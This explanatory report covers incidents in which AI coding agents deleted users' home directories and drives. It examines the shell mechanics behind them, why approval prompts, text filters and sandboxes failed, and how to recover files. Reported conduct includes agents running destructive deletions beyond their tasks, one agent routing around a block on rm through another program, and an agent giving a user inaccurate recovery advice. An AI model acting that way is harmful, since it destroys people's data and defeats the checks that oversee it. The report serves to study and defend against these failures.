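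The command in the August 2025 Cursor case would also fit this sequence. *Cursor AI Executes Destructive Command (‘rm -rf ~’) During Development Session* gives it as `rm -rf ~ && ls -la`. The user had asked for help with a web demo, which did not require deleting a home directory. Routine cleanup that deleted a stray project folder named `~` and then listed what was left would use exactly this line. But the report does not mention such a folder, so this explanation is unconfirmed.

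The listing after `&&` probably never ran, because macOS blocked some of the deletions and `rm` returns an error if it cannot delete something, even with `-f`.

Several commands remove a folder named `~` safely:

- `rm -rf ./~` works because the tilde is not at the start of the word.
- `rm -rf '~'` works as long as only one shell reads the command. In `ssh server rm -rf '~'`, the local shell removes the quotation marks, and the shell on the server then expands the tilde. `./~` has no quotation marks to lose.
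- `rmdir ./~/reports ./~` removes the two folders only if they are empty. If the agent forgot the `./` and ran `rmdir ~`, the command would fail because the home directory has files in it.
- `mv ./~ stray-folder` gives the folder a harmless name, so that the agent can look inside before deleting it. Without the `./`, this command would also fail in alice's project, because `mv` cannot move a folder into one of its own subfolders.

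### Wildcards and the working directory

A command can reach the home directory without a tilde. In `rm -rf *`, the shell replaces `*` with the names in the working directory, in alphabetical order. It normally leaves out hidden files and folders, whose names begin with a dot. The command contains no path, so its effect depends entirely on where it runs:

| Working directory | What `*` becomes | Result |
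|---|---|---|
| `/home/alice/project/build` | `app.css app.js` | Deletes the build output |
| `/home/alice` | `Desktop Documents Downloads project ...` | Deletes most personal files but spares hidden ones such as `.ssh` |
| `/` | `bin boot dev etc home ...` | Deletes everything that the account is allowed to delete |

By default, zsh prompts for confirmation when a person types `rm *`, but not when another program runs the command through `zsh -c`, as a harness may do. Bash has no such prompt.

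An agent emptying a build folder might run `cd build; rm -rf *`. If `build` does not exist, `cd` prints an error, the shell stays in the project directory, and `rm` deletes the files there instead. With `&&` in place of the semicolon, `rm` would not run after `cd` failed.

`&&` doesn't prevent a wipe when `cd` succeeds but switches to the wrong directory. In `cd $BUILD_DIR && rm -rf *`, an unset variable leaves `cd` with no argument, so `cd` switches to the home directory and `rm` deletes the files there.

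The working directory can also change between two commands. Some harnesses start a new shell for every command, so a `cd` lasts only until the end of its own line, while others carry the location over. An agent can lose track of which behavior applies. The working directory can also disappear, for example when the agent deletes or renames it. A shell that is already running stays attached to the deleted folder, but a new one has to start somewhere else. If the harness falls back to the home directory, the same `rm -rf *` command will target the files there.

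A full path, as in `rm -rf /home/alice/project/build`, always refers to the same location, and anyone reading the command can see what it will delete.

### Mike Wolak's case

The developer Mike Wolak filed issue 10077 on Claude Code's GitHub page on 21 October 2025. He was running Ubuntu in WSL2 (Windows Subsystem for Linux), which runs Linux in a virtual machine on Windows. According to Docker, Claude Code ran `rm -rf` from the root directory and deleted every file the user owned. The log contained thousands of "Permission denied" messages for `/bin`, `/boot` and `/etc`, but not the exact command.

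`rm -rf ~` would not have produced these error messages, because it would not have touched `/bin`. Plain `rm -rf /` is unlikely, because Ubuntu's `rm` refuses it unless the command includes an option that turns this protection off. Either `rm -rf /*` or `rm -rf *` run from the root directory would produce errors like these.

The full error messages could show whether the command was `rm -rf /*` or `rm -rf *` run in the root directory, since `rm` prints each path as it received it. The first command would produce errors with paths such as `/etc/hosts`, and the second would produce `etc/hosts`. Docker writes the folder names with a leading slash, which would point to `/*` if it copied them from the log. If it used the slash only to identify the folders, the working directory remains a possible cause.

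The errors also indicate that the command ran without administrator rights. It would have needed them to delete most of `/etc`, but not to delete the user's files in the home directory. Docker adds that Wolak had not turned off Claude Code's permission prompts.

Some later accounts confuse this case with LovesWorkin's. Yurukusa cites issue 10077 for a deletion in October 2025, but describes a Mac and a request to clean up an old repository, which are details of LovesWorkin's December case. The difference matters because Wolak's log suggests that the target was the root directory, while LovesWorkin's command named the home directory.

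### Empty variables

Scripts often keep a folder's path in a variable, as in `rm -rf "$BUILD"/*`. If `BUILD` contains `/home/alice/project/build`, the command empties that folder. If `BUILD` is unset, the shell replaces it with nothing, and the command becomes `rm -rf /*`. The quotation marks do not prevent this, because they only keep the value in one piece.

The CyberSec Guru's *Anatomy of a Catastrophe* describes a large loss of this kind on 19 July 2026. Udaya Kumar P L, who directs a project that documents ancient inscriptions for the Mythic Society in Bengaluru, was using Claude Code in WSL2 to clear an application's cache. The agent used `find` to look for cache folders and run a second shell on each one. With the search conditions left out, the command was:

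`find ... -exec sudo -u www-data sh -c "rm -rf \"$1\"/* 2>/dev/null" _ {} \;`

In the second shell, `$1` was supposed to hold the path of the folder that `find` had found. The double quotation marks allowed the outer shell to replace it too early:

1. The outer shell reads the text after `sh -c`. Double quotation marks do not stop variables, and `$1` has no value in this shell, so it becomes an empty string.
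2. `find` starts the second shell with the text `rm -rf ""/* 2>/dev/null`. It also supplies the cache folder's path, but nothing in the text refers to it any longer.
3. The second shell joins the empty string to `/*` and expands the result to every visible file and folder in the root.
4. `rm` starts deleting them. `2>/dev/null` discards its error messages, which would have shown that something was wrong.

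WSL2 mounts Windows drives as folders such as `/mnt/c` and `/mnt/d`, so the deletion spread from the Linux system to the user's Windows files. It ran for about four minutes, until Udaya shut WSL down. The Mythic Society lost roughly 15% of its archive, including the only photographs of some sites.

The blog explains the quoting correctly but gets the permissions wrong. It attributes the damage to elevated privileges, whereas `sudo -u www-data` runs a command under the web server's ordinary account. That account could still reach the Windows files, because WSL normally gives every Linux account the same access to them as the Windows user who started it. The web server's account normally could not delete the databases that the blog also lists as lost, so their loss is unexplained.

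Single quotation marks would have kept `$1` intact for the second shell:

`sh -c 'rm -rf "${1:?}"/*' _ {} \;`

As a further safeguard, `:?` makes the shell stop with an error if the variable is unset or empty, and it would have stopped even the wrongly quoted version before `find` started. `set -u`, which would have prevented the loss of 883 images in zsh, catches unset variables but not empty ones.

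Neither safeguard helps if the variable contains the wrong path. In August 2026, the developer Sebastien Guillemot lost a 700 GB home directory while Claude was testing a cleanup script. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports that he had asked for a script to give each agent its own folder in `/tmp`, the system's folder for temporary files, and delete that folder afterwards. The article attributes the loss to a "variable collision".

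A collision of this kind usually means that two parts of a program use the same variable name for different values. For example, if a test stores the path of the home directory in `dir`, and the cleanup code treats `dir` as its own temporary folder, `rm -rf "$dir"` deletes the home directory. According to Guillemot's own post, which Campbell (2026) shared on Mastodon, Claude instead ran `rm -rf` on the home directory to test a sandbox, and the sandbox did not work. Either way, the test put real files at risk. Setting `HOME` to a temporary folder with a few dummy files would have tested the script just as well.

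The path can also be wrong before the shell processes it. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*, also from August 2026, is about a Reddit user who had asked for a backup. The agent was using a Unix-style shell on Windows, in which `C:\Users` appears as `/c/Users`. It mistook the user's profile folder for a backup it had created in the wrong place, and ran `rm -rf` on the folder's full path in quotation marks. The path contained no tilde, wildcard or variable to expand, so `rm` received exactly what the model had written.

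### What rm refuses to delete

The version of `rm` on most Linux systems comes from the GNU project and has an option named `--preserve-root`, which is on by default. It compares each argument with the root directory and refuses to delete the root recursively. It does not protect anything else:

| Command | What GNU `rm` does |
|---|---|
| `rm -rf /` | Refuses |
| `rm -rf .` or `rm -rf ..` | Refuses |
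| `rm -rf /*` | Deletes whatever the account can delete |
| `rm -rf *` in the root | Deletes whatever the account can delete |
| `rm -rf ~` | Deletes the contents of the home directory |
| `rm -rf "$PWD"` | Deletes the working directory, although `.` means the same folder |

`rm`'s check against deleting the root directory does not stop `/*`, because the shell expands it first. `rm` receives `/bin`, `/boot`, `/home` and so on, none of which is the root. The check is therefore of little use against the mistakes agents have made. An empty variable can turn a path into either `/` or `/*`, and `/` is the safer result.

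Current versions of macOS come with a different `rm`, which also refuses `/`, `.` and `..` but accepts the home directory. To make `rm` refuse `~` on either system, a user has to replace the command with a modified one or have the harness check the path. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code now describes such a check. In the mode where sandboxed commands run automatically, an `rm` or `rmdir` that targets the root, the home directory or another critical system path still requires approval.

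GNU `rm` has another option, `--one-file-system`, that would have limited the July 2026 loss. It makes a recursive deletion skip any folder on a different file system from the argument it started with. `rm` would have entered `/mnt`, which is part of the Linux system, but skipped the Windows drives inside it. The option does not protect a home directory that is passed to `rm` as an argument.

### Why the system survives and the documents do not

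On Unix, permission to delete a file depends mainly on the permissions of the folder that contains it, rather than those of the file itself. Deleting a file changes the folder's list of contents, so the account needs permission to write to the folder. Marking a document read-only therefore protects it against editing but not against `rm -rf`.

Folders such as `/etc` and `/usr` belong to the administrator account, root, so an ordinary user's `rm` fails there, as Wolak's log shows. The user owns the home directory and nearly everything in it.

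The same rule explains why, as a poster in *Evil Claude Cursor* noted, the home folder itself survived and only the files under it were gone. On Linux, alice's home directory is an entry in `/home`, which belongs to root, so `rm -rf ~` can delete the contents of `/home/alice` but not the folder itself. It prints an error about the folder after emptying it.

macOS adds two protections of its own. System Integrity Protection (SIP) prevents even administrators from changing system files. Transparency, Consent and Control (TCC) makes a program ask the user before it opens folders such as Desktop and Documents. But a command generally inherits whatever access the user has given to the terminal or editor that started it. A developer who once clicked "Allow" so that Cursor could open a project on the desktop has also allowed `rm` to delete the desktop's contents when Cursor runs it.

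The user in the August 2025 case credited these protections with blocking some of the deletions. They had no Time Machine backup of the personal files that `rm` did delete.

Running the agent under a separate account gives the user's files the same protection as the system's. In the Hacker News thread about the December case, SoftTalker recommended giving Claude its own account without administrator rights, so that it could damage only its own home directory. In that account's shell, `~` would expand to the agent's home directory, not the user's.

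Other commenters replied that an agent in a separate account could still read or change any file whose permissions were open to everyone, and mjd preferred a container for this reason. Commenter oskarkk pointed out that on Linux, `find . -perm /o=w` lists files that every account can write to. The agent also needs write access to the project to do its work, so `rm -rf *` in the project folder would still delete the project.

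## Why approvals, filters and sandboxes did not stop the deletions

Three protections can stop a coding agent's command before it deletes anything. The harness may ask the user to approve the command, a filter may allow or block it based on its text, and a sandbox may keep it away from files outside the project. In the reported wipes, users had often turned these protections off, or the protections did not cover the destructive command. Zhong and colleagues found that failures of the harness's own protections contributed to 147 of their 290 reports, and problems with user approval to 105. Some reports count towards both figures.

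### What approval prompts miss

Auto-run removes the approval prompt. It played a part in 80 of the reports, and users understandably turned it on because a session can otherwise involve hundreds of prompts. In *Why cursor? why*, a Windows user running a February 2026 build of Cursor with auto-run on lost everything on the drive that held the project. The user doubted that confirmation would have helped, asking who would check "a thousand times during development" what the agent was doing with the files.

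In this case the user may have been right. Cursor staff thought the most likely cause was an encoding bug in that version, which could garble paths on computers set to Russian. If so, an approval prompt would have shown the correct path, as with the quoting fault.

A standing permission is narrower than auto-run but can still cover more than the user intended. According to Zhong and colleagues' summary of issue 2617 on Gemini CLI's GitHub page, the user clicked "allow always" during an `npm install`, which downloads the packages a JavaScript project needs. Gemini CLI then used `rm -rf` to delete the contents of the home directory, including the documents, downloads and desktop folders. The issue's number is lower than that of Gupta's issue, 4586, which places the wipe in mid-2025.

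It is unclear from the summary what "always" covered. Permission for `npm install` alone should not have allowed `rm`, so the user may have approved the whole shell tool, or a wider group of commands than the prompt suggested. The name of Claude Code's `acceptEdits` mode could also mislead users. According to Anthropic's documentation, the mode also automatically approves `rm`, `rmdir` and `mv`, though only for paths inside the working directory and any folders the user has added.

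When an approval prompt does appear, it shows the command but not the files the command will affect. Zhong and colleagues counted 31 reports in which this contributed to the problem. In their example, a user asked Codex to replace one word in a file outside the project. The prompt displayed a script that checked for the file, edited it and searched the result. It also included an option to turn off future prompts for `sed -i`, which can rewrite any file the account can write to.

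One report describes a Codex approval prompt that showed only the part of a command before `&&`, so the user could not read the rest before approving it.

Users also rely on the agent's description of a command. *AI Error* describes a Cursor user who was clearing unneeded files from an app and approved a command that the agent said would delete `node_modules`, a folder of downloaded packages. The command wiped a 756 GB drive with 25 years of photos and videos. The user admitted to not inspecting the command closely enough, but if the fault was in its quoting, closer inspection might not have helped.

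A reply in *Cursor Deleted/wiped my whole hard drive* describes a wipe with auto-run off, but this is an unconfirmed report.

Approval does sometimes work. A Copilot user asked the agent to move a file, and the agent proposed a command that would delete the whole folder. The approval prompt gave the user the chance to stop it, because the mistake was visible in the command's text and the user read it.

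### Approval fatigue and better-targeted prompts

People who answer many harmless prompts tend to stop reading them, which is known as approval fatigue. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users were more selective about plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude presented for approval.

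Most commands are safe, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself prove that people were careless. Anthropic therefore commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

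Anthropic published these results to justify replacing manual approval with its own automated review. The testers were also not working on their own files, so they had less to lose than a real user. That might explain part of the low overall rate, but it does not readily explain why the rate fell during a session, as it would if approval fatigue had set in.

Faults in the harness make approval fatigue worse and push careful users towards auto-run too. Zhong and colleagues list reports of Claude Code ignoring saved permissions and asking users to approve the same commands again. Codex also asked again on Windows, where the command in the prompt differed from the one PowerShell received, so the saved approval never matched.

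In *Agent's mis-quoted rmdir command recursively deleted my entire C:\ drive*, a discussion of the June 2026 wipe, Cursor staff recommended "Ask Every Time", which requires approval for every shell command. Someone replied that users would soon confirm dangerous commands by reflex, and proposed asking only about recursive or forced deletions. Staff agreed that this was the right direction, especially for deletions aimed at the root of a drive, the home directory or anything above the project.

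The June user's records show that the existing prompts were badly placed. Cursor recorded the user's approval for the built-in tool to delete a single file, but one step later the recursive `rmdir` ran with no recorded decision.

An approval prompt for every recursive deletion would have appeared before the June wipe, but it would have shown the path of the empty desktop folder. To warn the user properly, the harness would have to work out which folder the last shell would delete, or at least how many files. Even late in a long session, a user would be unlikely to confuse "delete 1 empty folder" with "delete 200 GB".

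### Filters that match text

A command filter compares a command with a list of patterns. A match can let the command run, block it or send it to the user. Filtering is quick and needs no help from the operating system, but it relies only on the command's text. Many commands can delete the same file, and what a command deletes can vary widely with the working directory, the value of a variable or the shell that interprets it. Zhong and colleagues attribute 52 of their reports to this weakness.

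Agents run into these gaps without intending to defeat the filter. In one report, Codex blocked `rm` even in full-access mode, and the agent treated the block as another error to work around, deleting the files through another program to finish its task.

The Cursor case with the clearest failure is *Cursor Deleted my D Drive*. The user, whose build dated from 22 January 2026, lost more than 350 GB although two settings were on: File-Deletion Protection and External-File Protection. The agent, running GPT-5.2, had been trying to remove a folder named `US` that it had created by accident. Afterwards it gave this as its command:

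`cmd /c "rmdir /s /q "US""`

In that form, the command should have deleted only `US`. It was probably another case of the quoting fault that sends `rmdir` to the root, with the backslashes lost when the user posted the command. The paths the agent quoted from its log, such as `\Adobe...` and `\cursor...`, again have no drive letter.

Neither setting applied to the command. Cursor staff explained that both cover edits and deletions made with Cursor's built-in tools, while terminal commands such as `rmdir /s /q` run directly in the shell. They gave the same explanation in *Cursor deleted all my files and programs on windows 2 times*. The settings' names suggest much broader protection. The D: drive user wrote that anyone with both turned on should feel fairly comfortable that such a loss was impossible.

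In June, staff gave a different answer from the one in January, saying that File-Deletion Protection "mainly catches `rm`". Cursor may have extended the setting to some shell commands by then, or the January answer may have left out an exception. Either way, the setting gave little protection on Windows, where agents often delete folders with `rmdir`, `rd` or `Remove-Item`.

The setting was also too coarse for some ordinary tasks. Zhong and colleagues describe a Cursor user who turned off deletion protection so the agent could remove duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project. A setting that allowed deletions in one folder during one task would have met the user's need without exposing other files.

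Cursor staff have suggested two further measures:

- **A denylist:** staff advised one user to list `rmdir`, `rd`, `Remove-Item` and `del /s` as commands that may not run automatically. But Zhong and colleagues found that Cursor's custom rules could only allow commands. In a version like that, the user would have to keep deletion commands off the list of allowed ones.
- **A rule in `.cursor/rules`:** this is an instruction for the model and does not block anything. Zhong and colleagues found 56 reports in which a model did not follow its instructions, sometimes because the harness had shortened a long conversation and the instruction was no longer in it.

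Filters can also fail because of programming errors. Corgea, a security company, says that earlier versions of Gemini CLI ignored detailed rules about shell commands in YOLO mode, so permission to run the harmless `echo` allowed any command. GitLab's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g*, an advisory dated 24 April 2026, describes Google's change to this behaviour.

### What a sandbox confines

A sandbox restricts a command regardless of its text. OpenAI explains that the operating system starts the command with reduced permissions, and the same limits apply to every program the command starts. If the sandbox allows writing only in `D:\gallery`, a misquoted `rmdir` that starts at the root of D: gets an error for every file outside that folder, no matter how many shells have parsed the path.

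A sandbox typically leaves the project folder exposed, because the agent has to write there. In one report, Claude Code ran `rm -rf` from the top of a code repository instead of from its build folder and destroyed at least 76 commits that existed nowhere else. The sandbox was off, but a typical one would have allowed the deletion too.

Sandboxes are often optional because they also block legitimate work. Package managers write to shared folders outside the project, and test programs create temporary files in unexpected places. Zhong and colleagues list sandboxes that blocked test suites, builds and access to the graphics processor. They count 41 reports in which a sandbox was too strict for the task, too loose to prevent the harm, or both.

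Some harnesses therefore fall back to running the command without the sandbox:

1. The agent runs a command in the sandbox.
2. The command needs a file outside the permitted folders, and the operating system refuses access.
3. The harness asks the user whether to run it again without the sandbox.
4. If the user agrees, the command has the user's full access.

The harness repeats the run partly because Landlock, a Linux mechanism that several harnesses use, lets a running program give up access but not regain it. To widen the command's limits, the harness has to start it again. The fallback also brings back the approval prompt, which the user now sees just after something has failed, when they have good reason to say yes. Zhong and colleagues found that repeated prompts of this kind led people to turn the sandbox off permanently.

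Codex users on Windows had particular trouble with the sandbox. Several reports describe it failing to start or denying access to every command, so users had to choose full access to work at all. In another report, the Codex app deleted files from Documents, Desktop and Dropbox after sandbox access errors. The 370 GB loss in the thread *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* happened in full-access mode.

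The same setting was involved in a group of deletions in July 2026. Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI, who said the company had investigated "a handful of reports" about GPT-5.6. Most commonly, Codex was in full-access mode with no sandbox or automatic review, and the model tried to set `HOME` to a temporary folder but mistakenly deleted the real home directory. This could happen, for example, if the agent changes `HOME` in one shell and cleans up in another, where `$HOME` has its usual value. A sandbox limited to the project would have blocked the deletion and returned an error.

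Sandboxing is also harder on Windows. macOS has Seatbelt, and Linux has Landlock and bubblewrap, but OpenAI found no ready-made equivalent on Windows that met its needs, so it built its own. An older version of OpenAI's *Sandboxing* page called the Windows sandbox experimental and recommended running Codex in WSL or a Docker container.

After another drive wipe in 2026, Cursor's staff said that the product lacks a file-system sandbox on Windows like those it uses on macOS and Linux. Its Windows users therefore had no sandbox to limit the damage from the quoting fault, and Cursor's deletion protection did not cover `rmdir`.

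### Six harnesses compared

Zhong and colleagues compared the protections in six harnesses in a paper dated September 2026. Vendors have since changed some of the defaults listed in its table. The table names Linux mechanisms for most of the sandboxes, so it does not show what protection a Windows user gets.

| Harness | Built-in tools outside the project | Default filter rules for shell commands | Rules users can add | Sandbox |
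|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Ask | About 150 | Wildcards | Opt-in, bubblewrap |
| Codex CLI | Ask to read, refuse to write | 120 | Command prefixes | On with fallback, Landlock |
| OpenCode | Ask | 10 | Wildcards | None |
| Gemini CLI | Refuse | 75 | Regular expressions | Opt-in, Docker |
| Cursor | Allow | None | Wildcards, to allow only | On with fallback, Landlock |
| VS Code Copilot | Refuse | 122 | Regular expressions, to allow or block | Opt-in, bubblewrap |

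The second column can give a false sense of security. Gemini CLI's built-in tools block access to files outside the project, but its shell tool moved Gupta's files out of the project and, in issue 2617, deleted a home directory. Having more filter rules does not necessarily make an agent safer either. Copilot's 122 rules take up 5,600 lines of code but still evaluate a command by its text.

### Models that review commands

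During 2026, vendors began using a second model to review the agent's commands before they reach the shell. Like a filter, the reviewing model works from the command's text, but it can also use the user's request and does not need a pattern for every way of deleting a file.

Claude Code's version is called auto mode. Anthropic tested it on the same dangerous commands it had shown the 1,053 testers. Auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%) and let 116 through, and its results did not get worse as sessions went on. It also sets aside very broad standing permissions, which many users had created. By June 2026, 5% of Claude Code's active command-line users allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed interpreters such as Python, which is nearly as broad.

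OpenAI describes its equivalent, Auto-review, as a separate agent that assesses Codex's requests to run something outside the sandbox. The agent replaces the user in step 3 of the fallback, where a tired person is most likely to approve the request.

*Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) tested a cheaper kind of reviewer, a decision model, which receives a proposed tool call and a set of yes-or-no questions and returns a probability for each answer without writing any text. The study tested 22 such models and two general ones on 2,643 invented tool calls. One rule covered actions that permanently delete something, and its recommended setting was to block them.

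The final test set contained 95 tool calls that met the deletion rule, but Beno did not publish a separate score for that rule. The published results combine 23 rules, covering problems from deletion to leaked passwords. With a one-sentence definition of each rule, the model Jev 1.14 detected 89.3% of the violations but also interrupted 77 of 252 harmless actions. When Beno added examples of what did and did not count as a violation, detection rose to 98.2% and interruptions of harmless actions fell to 12.

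These figures probably understate how often the deletion rule would interrupt a real user. The rule covers every permanent deletion, including `node_modules` and other files that a program can rebuild, so an agent that correctly clears a cache breaks it. Beno's 252 harmless actions include no such deletions. The tool calls were also synthetic, and Beno works for Agent Approve, whose product uses these models.

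However, the broad wording makes wipes easier to catch, because a reviewer that checks only whether a command deletes permanently does not have to work out where the path leads. It could stop the misquoted `rmdir` without detecting the quoting error. The rule permits moving files to the trash, so the agent could still clean up. The rule would not have saved the 883 images, because overwriting counts as replacement, which falls under a separate rule whose recommended setting is to ask the user.

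### Defaults at the end of 2026

Claude Code used to ask before every file write and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). Since 14 August, new sessions on most individual and team plans have started in auto mode, and later versions extended this to all plans. Codex instead relies mainly on its sandbox. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says the sandbox typically limits commands to the current workspace.

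The table gives the settings for interactive use. The entries for Gemini CLI come from Zhong and colleagues and may be out of date.

| Agent | Review before a shell command runs | Sandbox by operating system |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Auto mode on macOS, Linux and Windows | Opt-in |
| Codex | Asks when a command needs to leave the sandbox | On by default: Seatbelt on macOS, OpenAI's own on Windows, the Linux sandbox on Linux and in WSL2 |
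| Gemini CLI | Default rules decide; the user can add more | Opt-in |
| Antigravity | The user chooses at setup; Google advises new users to approve commands | Added in 2026, first on macOS and off by default, later on Windows |
| Cursor | Depends on the Auto-Run setting | On with fallback on Linux; Seatbelt on macOS; none on Windows, according to staff |

Claude Code's fixed rule for `rm` and `rmdir` commands aimed at critical paths also overrides standing permissions, according to Anthropic's documentation. The rule prompts the user even in the mode that skips other permission checks, unless the user turns the prompt off. It would cover a plain `rm -rf ~/`, the command in the May 2025 Cursor case.

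The rule works only for commands that Claude Code recognises as such deletions, and the misquoted Windows command names an ordinary folder. Anthropic has addressed a related problem in `acceptEdits` mode. Because Claude Code cannot reliably determine how PowerShell will parse a quotation mark or apostrophe, it asks the user about certain PowerShell commands whose arguments contain one.

If an agent generated the June 2026 command again on a Windows computer, the outcome would depend on the product. Codex's default sandbox should limit the loss to the workspace. Claude Code's auto mode would review the command and might block it. In Cursor with auto-run on, none of the protections its staff have described would reliably stop it.

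## Recovering deleted files and making deletions reversible

Whether a user can recover deleted files depends on what remains on the drive and whether another copy exists. Among the reports where Zhong and colleagues could establish the outcome, 40% involved permanent loss (23% total, 17% partial). Another 31% were easy to repair, for instance with a Git command, and 29% took substantial effort. These figures also cover overwritten files and leaked passwords, and a backup cannot make a leaked password secret again.

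### What a deletion leaves on the drive

`rm` and `rmdir` do not erase a file's contents. The US standards institute NIST's glossary entry *deleted file* describes such a file as "logically, but not necessarily physically, erased". Most Windows drives use the NTFS file system, which keeps an index called the master file table (MFT). According to Microsoft's *Master File Table (Local File Systems)*, every file has at least one MFT entry, which holds its size, dates, permissions, and either its contents or their location.

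Suppose that a command deletes `D:\gallery\notes.txt`. NTFS then makes three changes:

1. It removes `notes.txt` from the list of names in the `gallery` folder.
2. It marks the file's MFT entry as free. Portland State University's *NTFS Analysis* explains that a bitmap holds one bit per entry, 1 for an entry in use and 0 for a free one.
3. It marks the space that held the contents as free.

Deleting even a large file takes little time. The roughly 210,000 deletions in Cursor's July 2026 case took about 41 seconds, or more than 5,000 a second. At that rate, a user who stopped the command after ten seconds would already have lost about 50,000 files.

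Windows can give the freed entry and the freed space to any new file, and it may reuse one before the other, which affects what a recovery program can find. In a NIST presentation on testing such programs, Lyle (2012) distinguished between metadata-based recovery, which uses records such as MFT entries, and signature-based recovery, or file carving. A carving program ignores the index and searches the drive for byte patterns that mark the start of a known format, such as JPEG.

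| MFT entry | Contents | What a recovery program can return |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | Intact | The file under its own name |
| Reused | Intact | The contents without a name, if the program recognises the format |
| Intact | Overwritten | A file with the right name and the wrong data |
| Intact | Discarded by the drive | A file with the right name and size, filled with zeros |

Carving works best when a file's contents are stored in one piece. If the file system scattered them across the drive, the carving program may join parts of different files. CSAFE, a US forensic statistics centre, lists "extraneous material" among the limitations that a NIST review found in recovered files.

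A user who wants to recover files should stop writing to the drive at once. The user should not install a recovery program on it, save the recovered files there, or let the agent rebuild the project, which Antigravity reportedly tried to do on Tassos's D: drive. When the wiped drive is C:, Windows keeps writing temporary files to it, so the user should shut the computer down and connect the drive to another computer.

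### What TRIM discards

On a solid-state drive (SSD), a deleted file's contents may disappear even if nothing new is written. An SSD cannot overwrite data in place. It has to erase a large block of memory first, and it works faster if it receives a list in advance of the data the file system no longer needs. After a deletion, the operating system uses the TRIM command to send the drive a list of the freed areas. The drive usually returns zeros for those areas from then on and erases the old data later, in a background process called garbage collection.

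Windows normally sends TRIM commands as it deletes files. The command `fsutil behavior query DisableDeleteNotify` shows the setting, where 0 means TRIM is on. Ubuntu sends TRIM commands once a week by default, so someone who shuts down quickly after an `rm -rf` may still have recoverable data.

Because of TRIM, a recovery program can list thousands of files by name and then restore none of them. Microsoft says NTFS does not shrink the MFT when files are deleted, so Windows has no reason to include the MFT in a TRIM command. The names and sizes survive while the contents become zeros. In *[Windows] Agent Shell*, the thread on the July case, a Cursor staff member warned that undelete tools "mostly return empty file shells". Aleksey_Nm, who reported the case, wrote that many recovered MFT entries were filled with zeros, but the zeros were more likely in the contents that the entries pointed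 to.

NTFS can store the contents of a very small file, up to a few hundred bytes of text, inside its MFT entry, which TRIM does not erase. A short configuration file may therefore be recoverable when larger files on the same drive are not, until NTFS reuses the entry for a new file.

Forensic researchers have found that recovery from SSDs varies a good deal. *SSD Forensic* (2023) compared drives of the same capacity from different manufacturers and found that the survival of deleted data also depended on the type and size of the files and the time since deletion. Vieyra, Scanlon and Le-Khac (2019), in *Solid State Drive Forensics*, examined the effects of TRIM, the amount of data and the time a drive had spent switched on. They concluded that most procedures for hard disks still apply to SSDs. But Dahlan, Yudhana and Yuliansyah (2026), in *Static Forensic Analysis of File Carving on SSDs*,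 describe a lower success rate on SSDs than on traditional drives.

Switching an SSD off is still good advice because garbage collection needs power, but it cannot cancel TRIM commands the drive has already received. The agent in *CRITICAL BUG*, the Antigravity report from July 2026, told its user to shut down before Windows overwrote the deleted files. It also recommended recovery software because the files were, it said, "still physically magnetic" on the drive. That would be true of a hard disk, but the user had a laptop, which probably had an SSD. The agent's suggestion to check OneDrive for synchronised copies was more useful, as the user recovered most of the files from the cloud.

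### Two failed recoveries

Accounts differ slightly on how badly Recuva failed on Tassos's drive. Fudzilla reported that it recovered no media, while an article copied in the AI Incident Database says it could not salvage "most" of the files. Techlomedia reported that the recovered files would not open. TRIM would cause this if the D: drive was an SSD, and overwriting could too.

Bypassing the Recycle Bin only rules out the easy way of restoring files, and Recuva is designed to recover files deleted this way. The Register nonetheless blamed the permanent loss on the command bypassing the Recycle Bin.

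After the first of his two Antigravity wipes, David_Alves used the carving program PhotoRec and got back about 500,000 files without names, spread over 300 folders. He gave up, writing that PhotoRec was good for recovering one file but not a whole project. The code in one file of a software project refers to other files by path, so even a complete set of nameless files would not run.

He had also lost the recovery phrases for his cryptocurrency. If he kept them in a short text file, they may have been stored inside an MFT entry. In that case, a program that reads the MFT would have been more likely to recover them than a carving program. Searching the recovered text files for a few words he remembered would have been faster than opening them one by one.

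### Backups, snapshots and cloud sync

Since recovery is so unreliable, most users who got their files back had another copy. One of Zhong and colleagues' reports describes Codex deleting a 2,200-line code file that it considered unnecessary, which the user restored from an offline backup. The common kinds of copy fail in different ways:

| Copy | What it can restore | How a wipe can still affect it |
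|---|---|---|
| Backup on an unplugged drive | Everything up to the last backup | Not at all until someone plugs the drive in |
| Backup on a connected drive | The same, usually more recent | A command that reaches several drives can delete it |
| Snapshot on the same drive | The drive or folder at one moment | An agent with administrator rights can delete it |
| Cloud sync | Recent versions of the synchronised folders | The deletion spreads to the cloud and to other computers |
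| Git repository on a server | Everything the user committed and pushed | Newer local work has no copy there |

The command that emptied Tassos's D: drive did not affect the backup, which was on another drive. In the Mythic Society's case, the deletion spread from WSL2 to the Windows drives, so a backup on a second internal drive would not have been safe.

A snapshot records which blocks each file used at one moment. If a command later deletes a file, the file system keeps those blocks and does not send a TRIM command for them, because the snapshot still refers to them. The Linux file system Btrfs can take a snapshot of a home directory in about a second, and an agent could do this before every risky command.

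Zhong and colleagues object to relying on such snapshots because Btrfs and ZFS, another file system with this feature, use their own disk formats, so a user with an ordinary Linux drive would have to move all the data first. They also object that the snapshots mix the agent's changes with everyone else's, and that rolling back a whole file system may discard the user's own recent work. After a wipe, though, a user can copy only the missing folders out of the snapshot. Windows has a similar feature, shadow copies, but on most computers it does not cover a second drive unless the user turns it on there.

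Cloud sync offers limited protection against deletion because it keeps every copy the same. If an agent empties a synchronised folder, the sync program handles this like a deletion by the user and empties the other copies too. Services such as OneDrive and Dropbox keep deleted files for a limited time, typically 30 days on a personal account, so a user who notices the loss after that may be unable to recover them.

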